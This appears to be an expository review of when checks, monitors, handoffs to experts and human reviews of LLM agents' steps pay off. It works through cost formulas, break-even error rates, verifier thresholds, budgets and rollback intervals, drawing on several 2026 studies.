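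The tests covered six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems, with two tool-calling agents and one reasoning model. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, the method stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. Applying the whole-run threshold to the raw scores, without the accumulating ratio, kept false alarms to 12% but stopped only 36% of failing runs.

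The user chooses the limit, and the method does not ensure that stopping runs at that limit is worthwhile. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the method reduced token use by 16% and accuracy from 57% to 49%. It saved about two average runs' tokens for each correct answer lost, which is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth less than those tokens, and that would be unusual outside a benchmark.

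### How many false alarms a robot can afford

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculate the tolerable limit for one kind of alarm. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their theory also applies to language-model agents, though their numbers don't carry over directly. In their setup, an alarm stops the current attempt, resets the scene and starts again. A reset takes 1 unit of time, and the median successful attempt takes 0.1.

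Here p is the share of attempts that fail, h the share of failing attempts that the monitor flags and f the share of successful attempts that it flags. Their break-even false-alarm rate can be written as:

highest f = p/(1 − p) × h × (cost saved per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

This is the earlier limit with c = 0, because running the monitor is treated as free. A failed attempt leads to a reset either way, so catching it early saves only the time left in that attempt. A false alarm adds a whole reset and another attempt.

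One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved more than a centimetre for some time. With the first robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed, all by running out of time at step 220. The monitor flagged 88% of these failures, on average at step 133, which saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A false alarm lost about 1.24 units, 14 times what catching a failure saved. The monitor would therefore have broken even at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Each completed task took 0.0835 units more with the monitor than with no intervention, an increase of 28%.

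The limit on false alarms would not have been much higher for a better monitor. Even an ideal one that flagged every failure at the first step would have been worthwhile only if it interrupted at most 2.8–3.3% of successful attempts with this robot model and 2.0–2.4% with the other.

The researchers then compared several monitors on the usual measures for choosing between them. One of these is the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five measures of detection and timing gave 75 results, of which 61 favoured the monitor. But in all 15 combinations, acting on the alarms cost at least as much as never intervening.

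Choosing the threshold to minimise cost, in line with the slope formula, gave no clear improvement over never intervening in any of the eight cases tested. In five of them, the threshold was so strict that the monitor never raised an alarm on the test data.

Several features of the experiment make alarms look bad. Every failure was a timeout, so L was small. A robot that drops a glass or damages its own arm would lose far more. The researchers chose the costs themselves, although the first monitor still lost when they varied the value of a successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. When they weakened the robot model so that 34% of attempts failed, one monitor saved 0.043 units per task. Replacing the reset with a short scripted recovery movement cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly worthwhile with the two strong models.

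Restarting a software agent often takes fewer resources than restarting a robot. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, a 2026 study, describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that restarts coding runs predicted to fail. At a false-positive rate of 5%, above the ideal limit for the robots, the system used 14.6–20.4% fewer tokens.

High detection scores can also be misleading for reasons unrelated to cost. In the robot data, a score that measured only how long the attempt had lasted had a perfect AUROC, because all failures ran to the time limit. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) finds that a high AUROC can come from differences between easy and hard tasks or between strong and weak models. A monitor that has only learned which tasks are hard may not help decide whether to restart a particular run.

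### Runs that a flag rescues and runs that it spoils

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of acting on flags during language-model agents' runs. They trained a small model to predict from a partly completed run whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run.

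They tried this with three agent models on three benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA, a set of research-assistant tasks; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The table shows the success rate without the intervention and the change under the best of its four versions.

| Agent model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, −2.3 | 18.9%, −4.4 | 5.8%, +2.8 |
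| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 0.0 | 34.4%, −3.3 | 14.7%, +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, −25.5 | 46.7%, −30.0 | 16.1%, +0.5 |

Intervening helped only where the agents nearly always failed, and only Qwen's gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant. That gain was close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with two rates. The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that fail with it. If p is the share of runs that fail without intervention, then:

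change in success rate = p × recovery rate − (1 − p) × disruption rate

The change is positive when p is greater than disruption/(recovery + disruption). This is the net value formula, counting only the loss from failure. The recovery rate combines the hit rate with the chance that the repair works, and the disruption rate combines the false-alarm rate with the chance that a false alarm ruins a good run.

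In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed on 42 without intervention. Intervening rescued 7 of these (a 17% recovery rate) and spoiled 11 of the 58 successes (a 19% disruption rate). At these rates, intervening would help only if more than 53% of runs failed. On ALFWorld, a pilot test of 50 tasks gave a threshold of 82%, and about 89% of runs failed, so the pilot correctly predicted that intervening would help. But because so few runs succeeded, the pilot's estimate of the disruption rate is based on a handful of tasks.

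The paper's pooled counts fit its results less well. For GLM on the two question-answering benchmarks, there were 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would make intervention a clear success. But GLM's success rate never rose on either benchmark. The measured success rates are more reliable evidence than the pooled counts.

With Qwen on HotPotQA, the researchers tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and the best gave 54% success, against 57% without intervention. Intervening at random steps, as often as the trained predictor did, gave 49%, only slightly worse than the predictor's 51% at its standard threshold, so most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself.

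In one example, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and had the right answer at once. The system flagged its first step, so the agent began searching, which triggered another flag, and it ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In every disrupted run the researchers analysed, the agent had been right within its first two steps, so they recommend never intervening that early.

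They also calculated that a perfect predictor, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would gain 4 to 8 percentage points on HotPotQA. Running the agent twice and always picking the better run would gain 7 to 11, although this requires a way of telling which run is better. The predictor gains less because the agent often can't make use of the intervention even when it is failing.

### Equal risk, different best action

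A rule that redoes a step when its probability of error is high enough assumes that a redo is equally likely to work on every step. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, tested a case where this is false. Their agents worked on ALFWorld tasks, and a controller could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert or quit. The researchers replayed each run to a chosen point and tried all three actions from there to find out which was best. They measured regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best action.

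In a comparison of two controllers that differed only in their training, the one trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.51, while the one trained to predict the value of a handoff had a regret of 0.09.

The failure score did poorly because runs with the same high risk needed opposite responses. Among points where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Handing off was best when the expert could still save the run, and quitting was best when nobody could. No threshold on the failure score can separate the two groups.

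Making the probabilities more accurate doesn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues adjusted a confidence score to match actual outcomes, which cut its average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. This kind of adjustment changes the scores but keeps the runs in the same order, so a threshold can pick out only the same sets of runs as before. Refitting an agent's confidence, as Ding, Tomlin and Durrett did, improves the estimate of p but provides no information about r, F or whether a repair will succeed.

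In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, the controller that acted on predicted failure handed off 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. A controller trained on the results of handoffs handed off 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing off every task gave a success rate of 40%.

This gain is less impressive than it looks. The test scored a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small penalties for handoffs and steps, and the better controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start. The offline advantage also nearly disappeared on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only available intervention was for the same model to check its answer and try again. Choosing better when to intervene can't gain much if the only available repair is weak. Regret fell by 0.029 on one benchmark and by 0.019 on the other, and the second reduction was not statistically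 distinguishable from zero.

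## Choosing steps when the risk of error is uneven

### What targeting can gain

In the 20-step example, the average step has a 5% chance of being wrong. An owner can work out the gain from checking every step from that average alone, but deciding whether to check only some steps also requires knowing how the risk is spread across them.

With the example's checker, checking a step with error probability p has a net value of 15.3p − 0.6 units, which is zero at p = 3.9%. Because this value is linear in p, the total from checking every step depends only on the average of p. Targeted checking skips steps where a check would have negative net value, so its total also depends on how p varies across steps. The three runs below all have an average error probability of 5%.

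| Error probabilities of the 20 steps | Gain from checking every step | Gain from checking only steps above 3.9% |
|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 16 at 4%, 4 at 9% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 16 at 1%, 4 at 21% | 3.3 | 10.5 |

In the first run, every check gains 0.165 units, so skipping any step lowers the total. Checking every fifth step would gain only 0.66 units. In the second run, some steps are more than twice as risky as others, but every step's risk is above 3.9%, so the best policy is still to check them all. In the third run, checking a risky step gains 2.6 units and checking a safe one loses 0.45. Skipping the 16 safe steps avoids a loss of 7.2 units, which raises the total gain from 3.3 to 10.5.

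The same reasoning works for any run. Call the net value of checking a step v. Checking every step gains the sum of all the v's, and perfect targeting gains the sum of the positive ones. Perfect targeting therefore beats checking everything by the total loss on the steps where v is negative, and it beats checking nothing by the total gain on the steps where v is positive. If either total is close to zero, one of the two simple policies is almost as good as perfect targeting, and there is little reason to build a gate.

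### Stakes as well as uncertainty

A step can be worth checking even if it is very unlikely to be wrong. Suppose one of the safe steps releases the finished patch to customers, where an error loses 200 units instead of 20. With p still at 1%, the check gains 1.0 unit instead of losing 0.45. Suppose also that a risky step only writes a note that the agent will soon throw away, so that L is 2. Checking it loses 0.4 units, even though its error probability is 21%. A gate that ranked steps by uncertainty alone would check the note and skip the release.

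With the example's checker, a check is worthwhile when p(L − r) is above about 0.75 units. For a step with a 1% risk of error, L must be above about 76. This fits the experiment in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, in which AMV-Guard checked more often as the loss grew, even though the action and the memory stayed the same.

An owner can often set L in advance from the type of action, since a payment or a deletion has high stakes whatever the agent's reasoning. Estimating p is harder because it takes evidence about the particular step.

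### Where errors enter agents' runs

Targeting checks at particular steps can help only if some steps are riskier than others in real runs and something observable distinguishes them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which were attempts to answer research questions. The language model Claude, following a written protocol, read each run in full and marked the earliest mistake whose effects carried through to the final failure.

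In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median mistake came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Across all 95 runs, agents made 58 of the mistakes while planning or carrying out an action. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the mistakes, and invented facts or results for 26%.

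This suggests that plans and early factual claims deserve more checks than later steps, but the figure of 18% probably exaggerates how uneven the risk is. The annotator recorded the first mistake that led to the failure, and when a run has several, the first tends to come early. If errors were equally likely at every point, the first of two mistakes would have a median position of 29%, and the first of three 21%. The annotator found a second, independent mistake in 34 of the 95 runs, so this explains some of the pattern but probably not all of it. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how likely an early step is to be wrong, which would require counting the early steps that went well.

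The best places to check also vary between systems. In runs of CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents for each question, 39% of the original mistakes were fabrications, and 20% occurred at the start, usually because the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task. In runs of Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, 7% were fabrications and none occurred at the start. Always checking the task description would therefore have been useful in CaptainAgent but wasted effort in Magentic-One.

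In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, which is a possible signal for a gate. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those 68 runs. The researchers judged that an independent model reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the mistakes, compared with 33% for human review and 21% for software tests. These figures are estimates from reading the records, since nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. The annotations are also less certain than human ones. No human checked the sample, though the marked step was within one step of an existing human label in 59% of the 88 runs.

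Coding agents provide more direct evidence that steps differ. Zou and colleagues found that agents solved slightly more tasks when checked only at the steps that finish a task, about 4% of all steps, than when checked at every fifth step.

### What a gate may cost

The gate's cost applies to all 20 steps. The table shows how the gate's mistakes and cost affect the run with four risky steps, assuming the gate always selects five steps.

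| Risky steps selected | Safe steps selected | Gain before the gate's cost | Highest gate cost per step at which it beats checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 | None |

The gate in the second row finds three of the four risky steps, but it beats checking everything only if it costs less than 0.18 units per step, about a third of the cost of a full check. A second language model that reads the whole step before deciding whether to check it would probably cost more than that. The last row shows the average result of picking five steps at random.

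Missing a risky step loses 2.6 units, and selecting a safe one loses 0.45. Selecting up to five additional safe steps is therefore worthwhile if it catches one more risky step. A gate that selected all four risky steps and seven safe ones would gain 7.3 units, compared with 6.9 for the gate that selected three risky steps and two safe ones.

### Gates with inaccurate probabilities

A gate that separates risky steps from safe ones perfectly can still lose its whole advantage if its probabilities are wrong. If its estimates are a seventh of the true values, the risky steps appear to have a 3% risk. No step is then above the 3.9% threshold for checking, so the agent checks nothing and gains nothing. If its estimates are five times the true values, the safe steps appear to have a 5% risk, and the agent checks everything. It gains 3.3 units minus the cost of the gate, which is less than it would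 gain by checking everything without the gate.

An error in the estimate of p causes a loss only if it puts the step on the wrong side of 3.9%, and the loss is then 15.3 times the distance between the true p and 3.9%. The estimate must be off by at least that distance, so the loss on a step is never more than 15.3 times the error in the estimate. Small errors near the threshold therefore do little damage, and the loss is largest when a very risky step is confidently estimated to be safe.

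Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a bound of this kind for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, and a handoff carries a loss of 1 unit and an error a loss of 20, the small model should hand over at the end of its work when its own chance of being right is below 0.9 − 1/20, or 85%. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the human who takes over as always right, which raises the threshold to 1 − 1/20, or 95%. That paper also contains a proof that the expected loss rises as the agent's estimate of its own accuracy gets further from the truth. Shaikh concludes that better probabilities help more than a more sophisticated rule for using them. His only test on real models used one pair of coding models and supported two of his three predictions.

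The most obvious gate signal is the agent's own stated confidence, but it often works badly. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models stated average confidences of 0.83 to 0.95, with almost no difference between right and wrong decisions. Taken literally, this is an average error probability of 5–17%, so an agent using the example's threshold would tend to check everything. A policy that used only confidence, with its threshold tuned on separate data, never changed what any of the models did. Policies based on the state of the workflow did better.

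The same study shows that accurate probabilities don't guarantee good sorting of right decisions from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B had an average gap of only 0.10 between its confidence and its accuracy, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 for picking out wrong decisions, which is closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect sorting (1.0).

Owners can correct a gate's probabilities using past results, but the corrected gate may still accept more errors than intended. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a gate meant to allow about 10% errors among the decisions it accepted allowed 14% on new data, probably because the researchers used the same 1,000 decisions to correct the probabilities and to choose the threshold. The corrected probabilities fitted those decisions too closely, which made the threshold look safer than it was. One wrong judgement about the severity of a security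 incident had a corrected confidence of 1.0, so it would have gone unchecked at any threshold.

The handoff tests on ALFWorld showed that predicting failure can be a poor guide to what to do next. The system in *LEASH* (2026) has the same limitation. It passes computer tasks from a weak model to a strong one when the weak model seems uncertain. A gate can also miss a whole class of errors, which is more serious than missing a few at random.

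### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

How well a gate chooses which cases to send for review can matter more than how accurate the agent is. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence. Among rules for sending audits to a clinician, their method finds the cheapest one that reaches a target accuracy, then tests it on new cases.

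Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would rank slightly higher on a leaderboard of accuracy alone, but it needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits.

These numbers are surprisingly high. If a clinician corrected every error in a random 12% of GPT-5.4's audits, accuracy would rise to 76% on average. Part of the difference may arise because the method requires statistical evidence that the rule meets the target, which calls for a margin above 76%. The rest would have to come from clinicians making mistakes or confidence scores picking the wrong audits. The results show that the amount of review can differ greatly between equally accurate agents, but they don't show that the agents' confidence was useful for deciding which audits to review.

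An owner who finds it hard to put a cost on an error can set a target accuracy instead of L, but the target still implies a cost. If the cheapest rule that meets the target sends audits to a clinician whenever the chance of error is above 20%, and clinicians are always right, the owner is treating one error as costing the same as five reviews.

### Accept, redo or pay for the strong check

An agent can accept a step, run the full check on it, or, if the preliminary score is bad enough, redo it without the full check. A gate that only decides whether to run the full check leaves out the last option. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, works out how to choose among the three.

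In their setup, a weak verifier gives each response a score between 0 and 1, such as a model's rating of its own answer. They treat the verdict of a strong verifier, such as a human expert, as correct. The policy accepts a response if its score is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below a lower one, and sends it to the strong verifier if the score is in between.

They prove that a policy of this form is optimal if the weak score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of responses with a score of 0.7 are right, and so on for every score. The proof compares the expected cost of the three options at each score. For a step with error probability p and a strong check that makes no mistakes, the costs are:

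- accept: pL
- redo without checking: pr + (1 − p)F
- run the strong check: c + pr

The strong check has the lowest expected cost when p is between c/(L − r) and 1 − c/F, which is between 2.6% and 50% with the example's costs. The range shrinks as c rises and disappears when c reaches 0.95, almost the cost of redoing the step. Above that, the agent should never check and should redo any step with a risk above 5%.

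This also exposes a weakness in the 20-step example. With the imperfect checker and a redo that always works, checking is best only for steps whose risk is between 3.9% and 8.5%. On the risky steps, redoing without a check gains 3.2 units, compared with 2.6 from checking first. But if a redo fails 5% of the time, r and F rise to 2, and checking is best between 4.8% and 24%, which includes the risky steps again. If the redo is as risky as the original step, with a 21% chance of failure, redoing without a check loses 1.0 unit, while checking first gains 1.6.

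To be useful, the weak score must be sharp as well as calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues call scores sharp when they are often close to 0 or 1. A score that gave every step the average risk of 5% would be perfectly calibrated but would not help to choose between steps. The sharper the score, the fewer strong checks the agent needs.

Real scores may not be calibrated, so the researchers also designed Selective Strong Verification, an algorithm that doesn't assume calibration. The owner limits the share of wrong responses that the agent may accept without a strong check and the share of correct ones that it may reject without one. When a strong check finds a wrong response, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the response scored above it, and otherwise lowers the threshold slightly. When a strong check finds a correct response, the algorithm lowers the lower threshold if the response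 scored below it, and otherwise raises the threshold slightly.

The algorithm also sends a small random share of confidently scored responses to the strong verifier. Without these checks, it could accept a long series of wrong responses and never detect the errors.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of tasks and any weak verifier. With high probability, each error rate stays below the owner's limit plus a margin that shrinks slowly as evidence accumulates. If the algorithm sends one confident response in ten for a strong check, and the owner wants 95% confidence, the margin after 1,000 wrong responses is at least 30 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 100,000 wrong responses, which an agent with a 5% error rate would take 2 million steps to produce.

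The measured error rates were much closer to the limits than this. In tests on mathematics problems and Sudoku puzzles with both limits set to 15%, they settled near 15%. In the Sudoku test, a model filled in one digit at a time, and each digit was a step to accept, reject or check.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak score only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
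| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Strong check at every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With limits of 1%, the algorithm used 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer than the 5.32 used when checking every step, and its solve rate was 1.1 percentage points lower. The first 1.24 checks per puzzle added one solved puzzle for every 23 checks, but going from 2.87 to 5.32 added one for about every 220. Checking every step is therefore worthwhile only if a solved puzzle is worth more than about 220 strong checks.

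The researchers did not compare their method with assigning the same number of strong checks at random, but the table allows a rough comparison. An owner who checked every step in 39% of the puzzles and relied on the weak score in the rest would use 2.06 strong checks per puzzle and solve about 37.7%. The algorithm solved 42.1% with the same number of checks, so choosing which steps to check added about 4 percentage points.

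The savings were smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. On these problems the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all responses. Because the thresholds depend on the score and not on what the response is about, the error rate could be far above the limit on one type of task and below it on another.

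### A fixed budget

So far, the agent could run every check worth its cost, but an owner may limit total spending. The agent should then rank checks by gain per unit of cost and run them in that order until the budget runs out. In the next example, six checks are worth doing, all with the usual hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| Check | Number | Gain from each, before its cost | Check cost | Gain per unit of cost |
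|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky edit (p = 21%, L = 20) | 4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Release to customers (p = 1%, L = 200) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Database change with a long test suite (p = 21%, L = 30) | 1 | 4.8 | 3 | 1.6 |

Checking all six steps would cost 5.5 units. With a budget of 2.5, the agent should check the four edits and the release, for a net gain of 11.4 units. The check on the database change has the largest gain, but it ranks last because it costs six times as much as each of the others.

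The limit has the same effect as adding a charge of λ for each unit spent on checks. With this charge, the agent runs a check only when its gain per unit is above 1 + λ. Any λ between about 0.6 and 2 gives the same choice as the budget of 2.5. Setting λ = 1 effectively doubles the cost of each check and raises the break-even error probability for an ordinary edit from 3.9% to 7.2%.

The price is more practical than the ranking because an agent can't rank steps it hasn't reached yet, but it can compare each step with a price the owner has set from earlier runs. If agents often run out of budget before the end, the price is too low.

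Ranking by gain per unit of cost isn't always optimal when some checks are large. With a budget of 5, the ranking selects the same five checks and leaves 2.5 units unspent, because the database check doesn't fit. Replacing the release check with the database check would raise the net gain from 11.4 to 12.2.

Limits on questions to users work similarly. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Limits of one to three questions reduced the attention required of users by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. Each question counted as 1 to 3 units of attention, depending on another model's ratings of how hard it was to read and whether it was avoidable.

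Averaged over the three limits, reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 and attention from 29.5 to 13.7, both on 0–100 scales. The limits are therefore worthwhile for users who value saving a point of attention at more than about 0.3 points of reward. A limit reduces the number of questions but does not ensure that the agent asks the best ones. When a model also reviewed each question against the user's earlier answers, attention fell by a further 13% with little loss of reward.

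They also tested a gate that asked a question if the answer was expected to remove enough uncertainty about the user's needs. In customer service, the gate reduced reward by 2 points and saved no attention. This fits the earlier point that a drop in uncertainty is a poor measure of what an answer is worth.

### Several agents, one reviewer

When several agents depend on the same person, each request for that person's attention delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information needed to finish their task. In each period, an agent can search for the information, continue with other parts of the task, or ask the person. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. Each unfinished task incurs a loss of w per period.

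To find the price, they first calculate the lowest expected cost for each task if it had the person to itself. They then calculate the lowest cost for two tasks that share the person. The pairwise price of attention is the difference between the cost of sharing and the sum of the two separate costs. In the simplest case, when both agents need an answer and can do nothing else in the meantime, the price is:

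min(w₁, w₂)/a

The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait an additional 1/a periods on average, where a is the probability that the person is available in a given period. If a is 1/2 and the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, the agent with the lower delay cost waits two more periods on average, so the price is 2.

A price like this can be used directly in the break-even formula. Suppose the reviewer in the 20-step example is a person who is available half the time, and one other agent is waiting with a delay cost of 1 unit per period. Reviewing a step before attending to that agent delays it by two periods, so the effective check cost rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the break-even error probability from 3.9% to 17%. With three agents waiting, the break-even probability rises to 43%, and the steps with a 21% risk of error are no longer worth reviewing.

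The ranking method for a single budget can fail here. The researchers prove that no score based on a task alone always gives the right order. In their example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and a search has a 75% chance of finding its missing information. Task B is less urgent, and a search has only a 10% chance. With just these two tasks, answering A first is slightly better, with an expected cost of 6.10 against 6.14. Adding a task C that only the person can help with makes answering B first better, at 7.36 against 7.65, because A's search can run while the person answers B, and if it succeeds, the person is free to help C.

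A busy agent can also do best by asking sooner, because it can continue its other work while it waits for the answer, whereas a search would take time away from that work. In one case, the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75% when a single unit of other work was added. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses the person's time.

The researchers' policy estimates the cost of each possible choice by adding up the pairwise prices. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18–31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once and then asking. But a policy that ignored the other tasks was only 1.24% above the optimum, so most of the improvement over the simple rules came from weighing up searches and questions properly for each task. The pairwise prices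 matter more with more agents, and with 48 tasks they reduced the average cost by 12.1% compared with ignoring the other tasks.

In a test with language-model agents doing procurement tasks, the prices made a clear difference only when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. The saving averaged 11.2% in that case, but it varied so much between the ten sets of tasks that the estimate is very uncertain. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the policy made the same choices as one that ignored the other agents.

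The policy also depends on good estimates of how often the person is available. When the researchers made it underestimate this probability by 0.2, its cost was 0.74% above the optimum on average and 10.3% above in the worst case. The policy that ignored the other tasks did better, averaging 0.53% above the optimum. The model also assumes that the person's answers are always right, so it accounts for delay but not for the mistakes a hurried reviewer would make.

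## Errors that carry forward and the interval between checks

The calculations so far add a separate loss L for every uncaught error. If one bad step spoils the result, catching one error out of two does not reduce the loss.

### When one uncaught error ruins the run

Take the 20-step run again, with a 5% error probability at each step, but charge a single loss of 20 units if the final result is wrong for any reason. To isolate the effect of this change, suppose the checker still catches 80% of wrong steps but never raises a false alarm, and repairs cost nothing. An unchecked step is then right 95% of the time and a checked step 99% of the time. If the agent checks m of the 20 steps:

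probability of success = 0.99^m × 0.95^(20 − m)

The run succeeds 36% of the time with no checks and 82% of the time with every step checked. Each check multiplies the probability of success by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, so each adds more than the one before, from 1.5 percentage points for the first to 3.3 for the last.

The table shows the result when each check costs 0.4 units.

| Steps checked | Probability of success | Loss avoided | Cost of checks | Net gain |
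|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 48% | 2.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 14 | 64% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 82% | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1.2 |

Checking all 20 steps is worthwhile even though no single check is worthwhile on its own. The checks are complements, meaning each is worth more when the agent also runs the others. An owner who considered them one at a time would reject the first and miss the gain from checking every step. AMV-Guard had the same problem when it valued checks one at a time and an action relied on two doubtful facts.

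When the steps are alike, the net gain falls with the first checks added and then rises ever more steeply, so the best policy is always to check every step or none. In this example, checking every step is best if a check costs less than 0.46, and checking none is best if it costs more. Judging one check at a time gives the wrong answer in both cases. At a cost of 0.35, the first check lowers the net gain even though checking every step is best. At a cost of 0.6, an owner who already checks every step would lose by dropping any one check but gain by dropping them all.

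Repairs and false alarms add a fixed average amount to the cost of each check, so they move the dividing line without changing the pattern. With the original values (c = 0.5, r = 1, f = 0.1 and F = 1), each check has a total cost of 0.635 units. Checking every step then loses 3.5 units, whereas it gained 3.3 when each error had its own loss. Checks can save less here because the expected loss without them is only 12.8 units instead of 20. Checking every step becomes worthwhile again if a ruined run loses more than about 28 units, which seems a modest loss for a whole run's work.

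Checking all steps or none tends to be best when the steps have similar risk. When risks differ, checking only the riskiest steps can be better. Suppose 4 steps have a 21% risk and 16 have a 1% risk, with free repairs and a check cost of 0.4 units, as before. Checking the four risky steps raises the probability of success from 33% to 72%, for a net gain of 6.1 units. Checking the other 16 as well raises it to 82%, but those checks use 6.4 units and save only 2.0.

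### Rolling back to the last accepted state

In that model, each check covers one step, but a single check can often cover several, as when an agent edits four files and then runs one test suite. If the tests fail, the agent rolls back and redoes the four edits. The owner therefore has to choose how many steps to put between checks.

Zhao and colleagues work out the cost under four assumptions. Each step is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Once a step is wrong, the state stays wrong until a rollback. The check at the end of a segment never makes a mistake. And it costs c, however long the segment is. For a run of n steps with a check after every k:

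- One attempt at a segment costs k + c.
- The attempt passes if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − p)^k.
- The agent therefore needs 1/(1 − p)^k attempts per segment on average.
- The run has n/k segments.

Multiplying these together gives the expected cost of the run:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − p)^(−k)

The next table applies the formula to a 16-step run with the GPT-6 Astra values from the arithmetic chains, p = 0.049 and c = 0.874.

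| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment | Expected cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 23.8 |
| 8 | 1.49 | 26.5 |
| 16 | 2.23 | 37.7 |

Checking every step uses 14 units on checks before any retries. Checking only at the end uses less than one unit per attempt, but more than half of the attempts fail, and each failure discards 16 steps. Checking after every fourth step uses fewer units in total than either.

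The error loss L doesn't appear in the formula because the agent repeats each segment until a perfect check accepts it, so the finished run is always correct. L still determines whether to check at all. An unchecked run uses 16 units and has a 55% chance of incurring the loss, so checking every fourth step is better if L is more than about 14 units.

To find the best interval, write β = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The cost per step is then (1 + c/k)e^(βk). The first factor falls as k grows, because more steps share each check, and the second rises, because failures become more frequent. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives k(k + c) = c/β, and the positive solution is:

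k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

With the Astra values, k* is 3.8. The best whole number is always one of the two on either side of k*, and here it is 4. Any interval from three to six steps has a cost per step within 4% of the minimum, so an owner doesn't need precise estimates of p and c to choose a good interval.

By the same formula, checking after every step uses less computing than checking after every second step (T(1) < T(2)) only if c is below 2p/(1 − 2p), which is 0.11 units when p = 0.049. A check that uses most of a step's computing, as Astra's did, is far above that limit, so it isn't worth running at every step.

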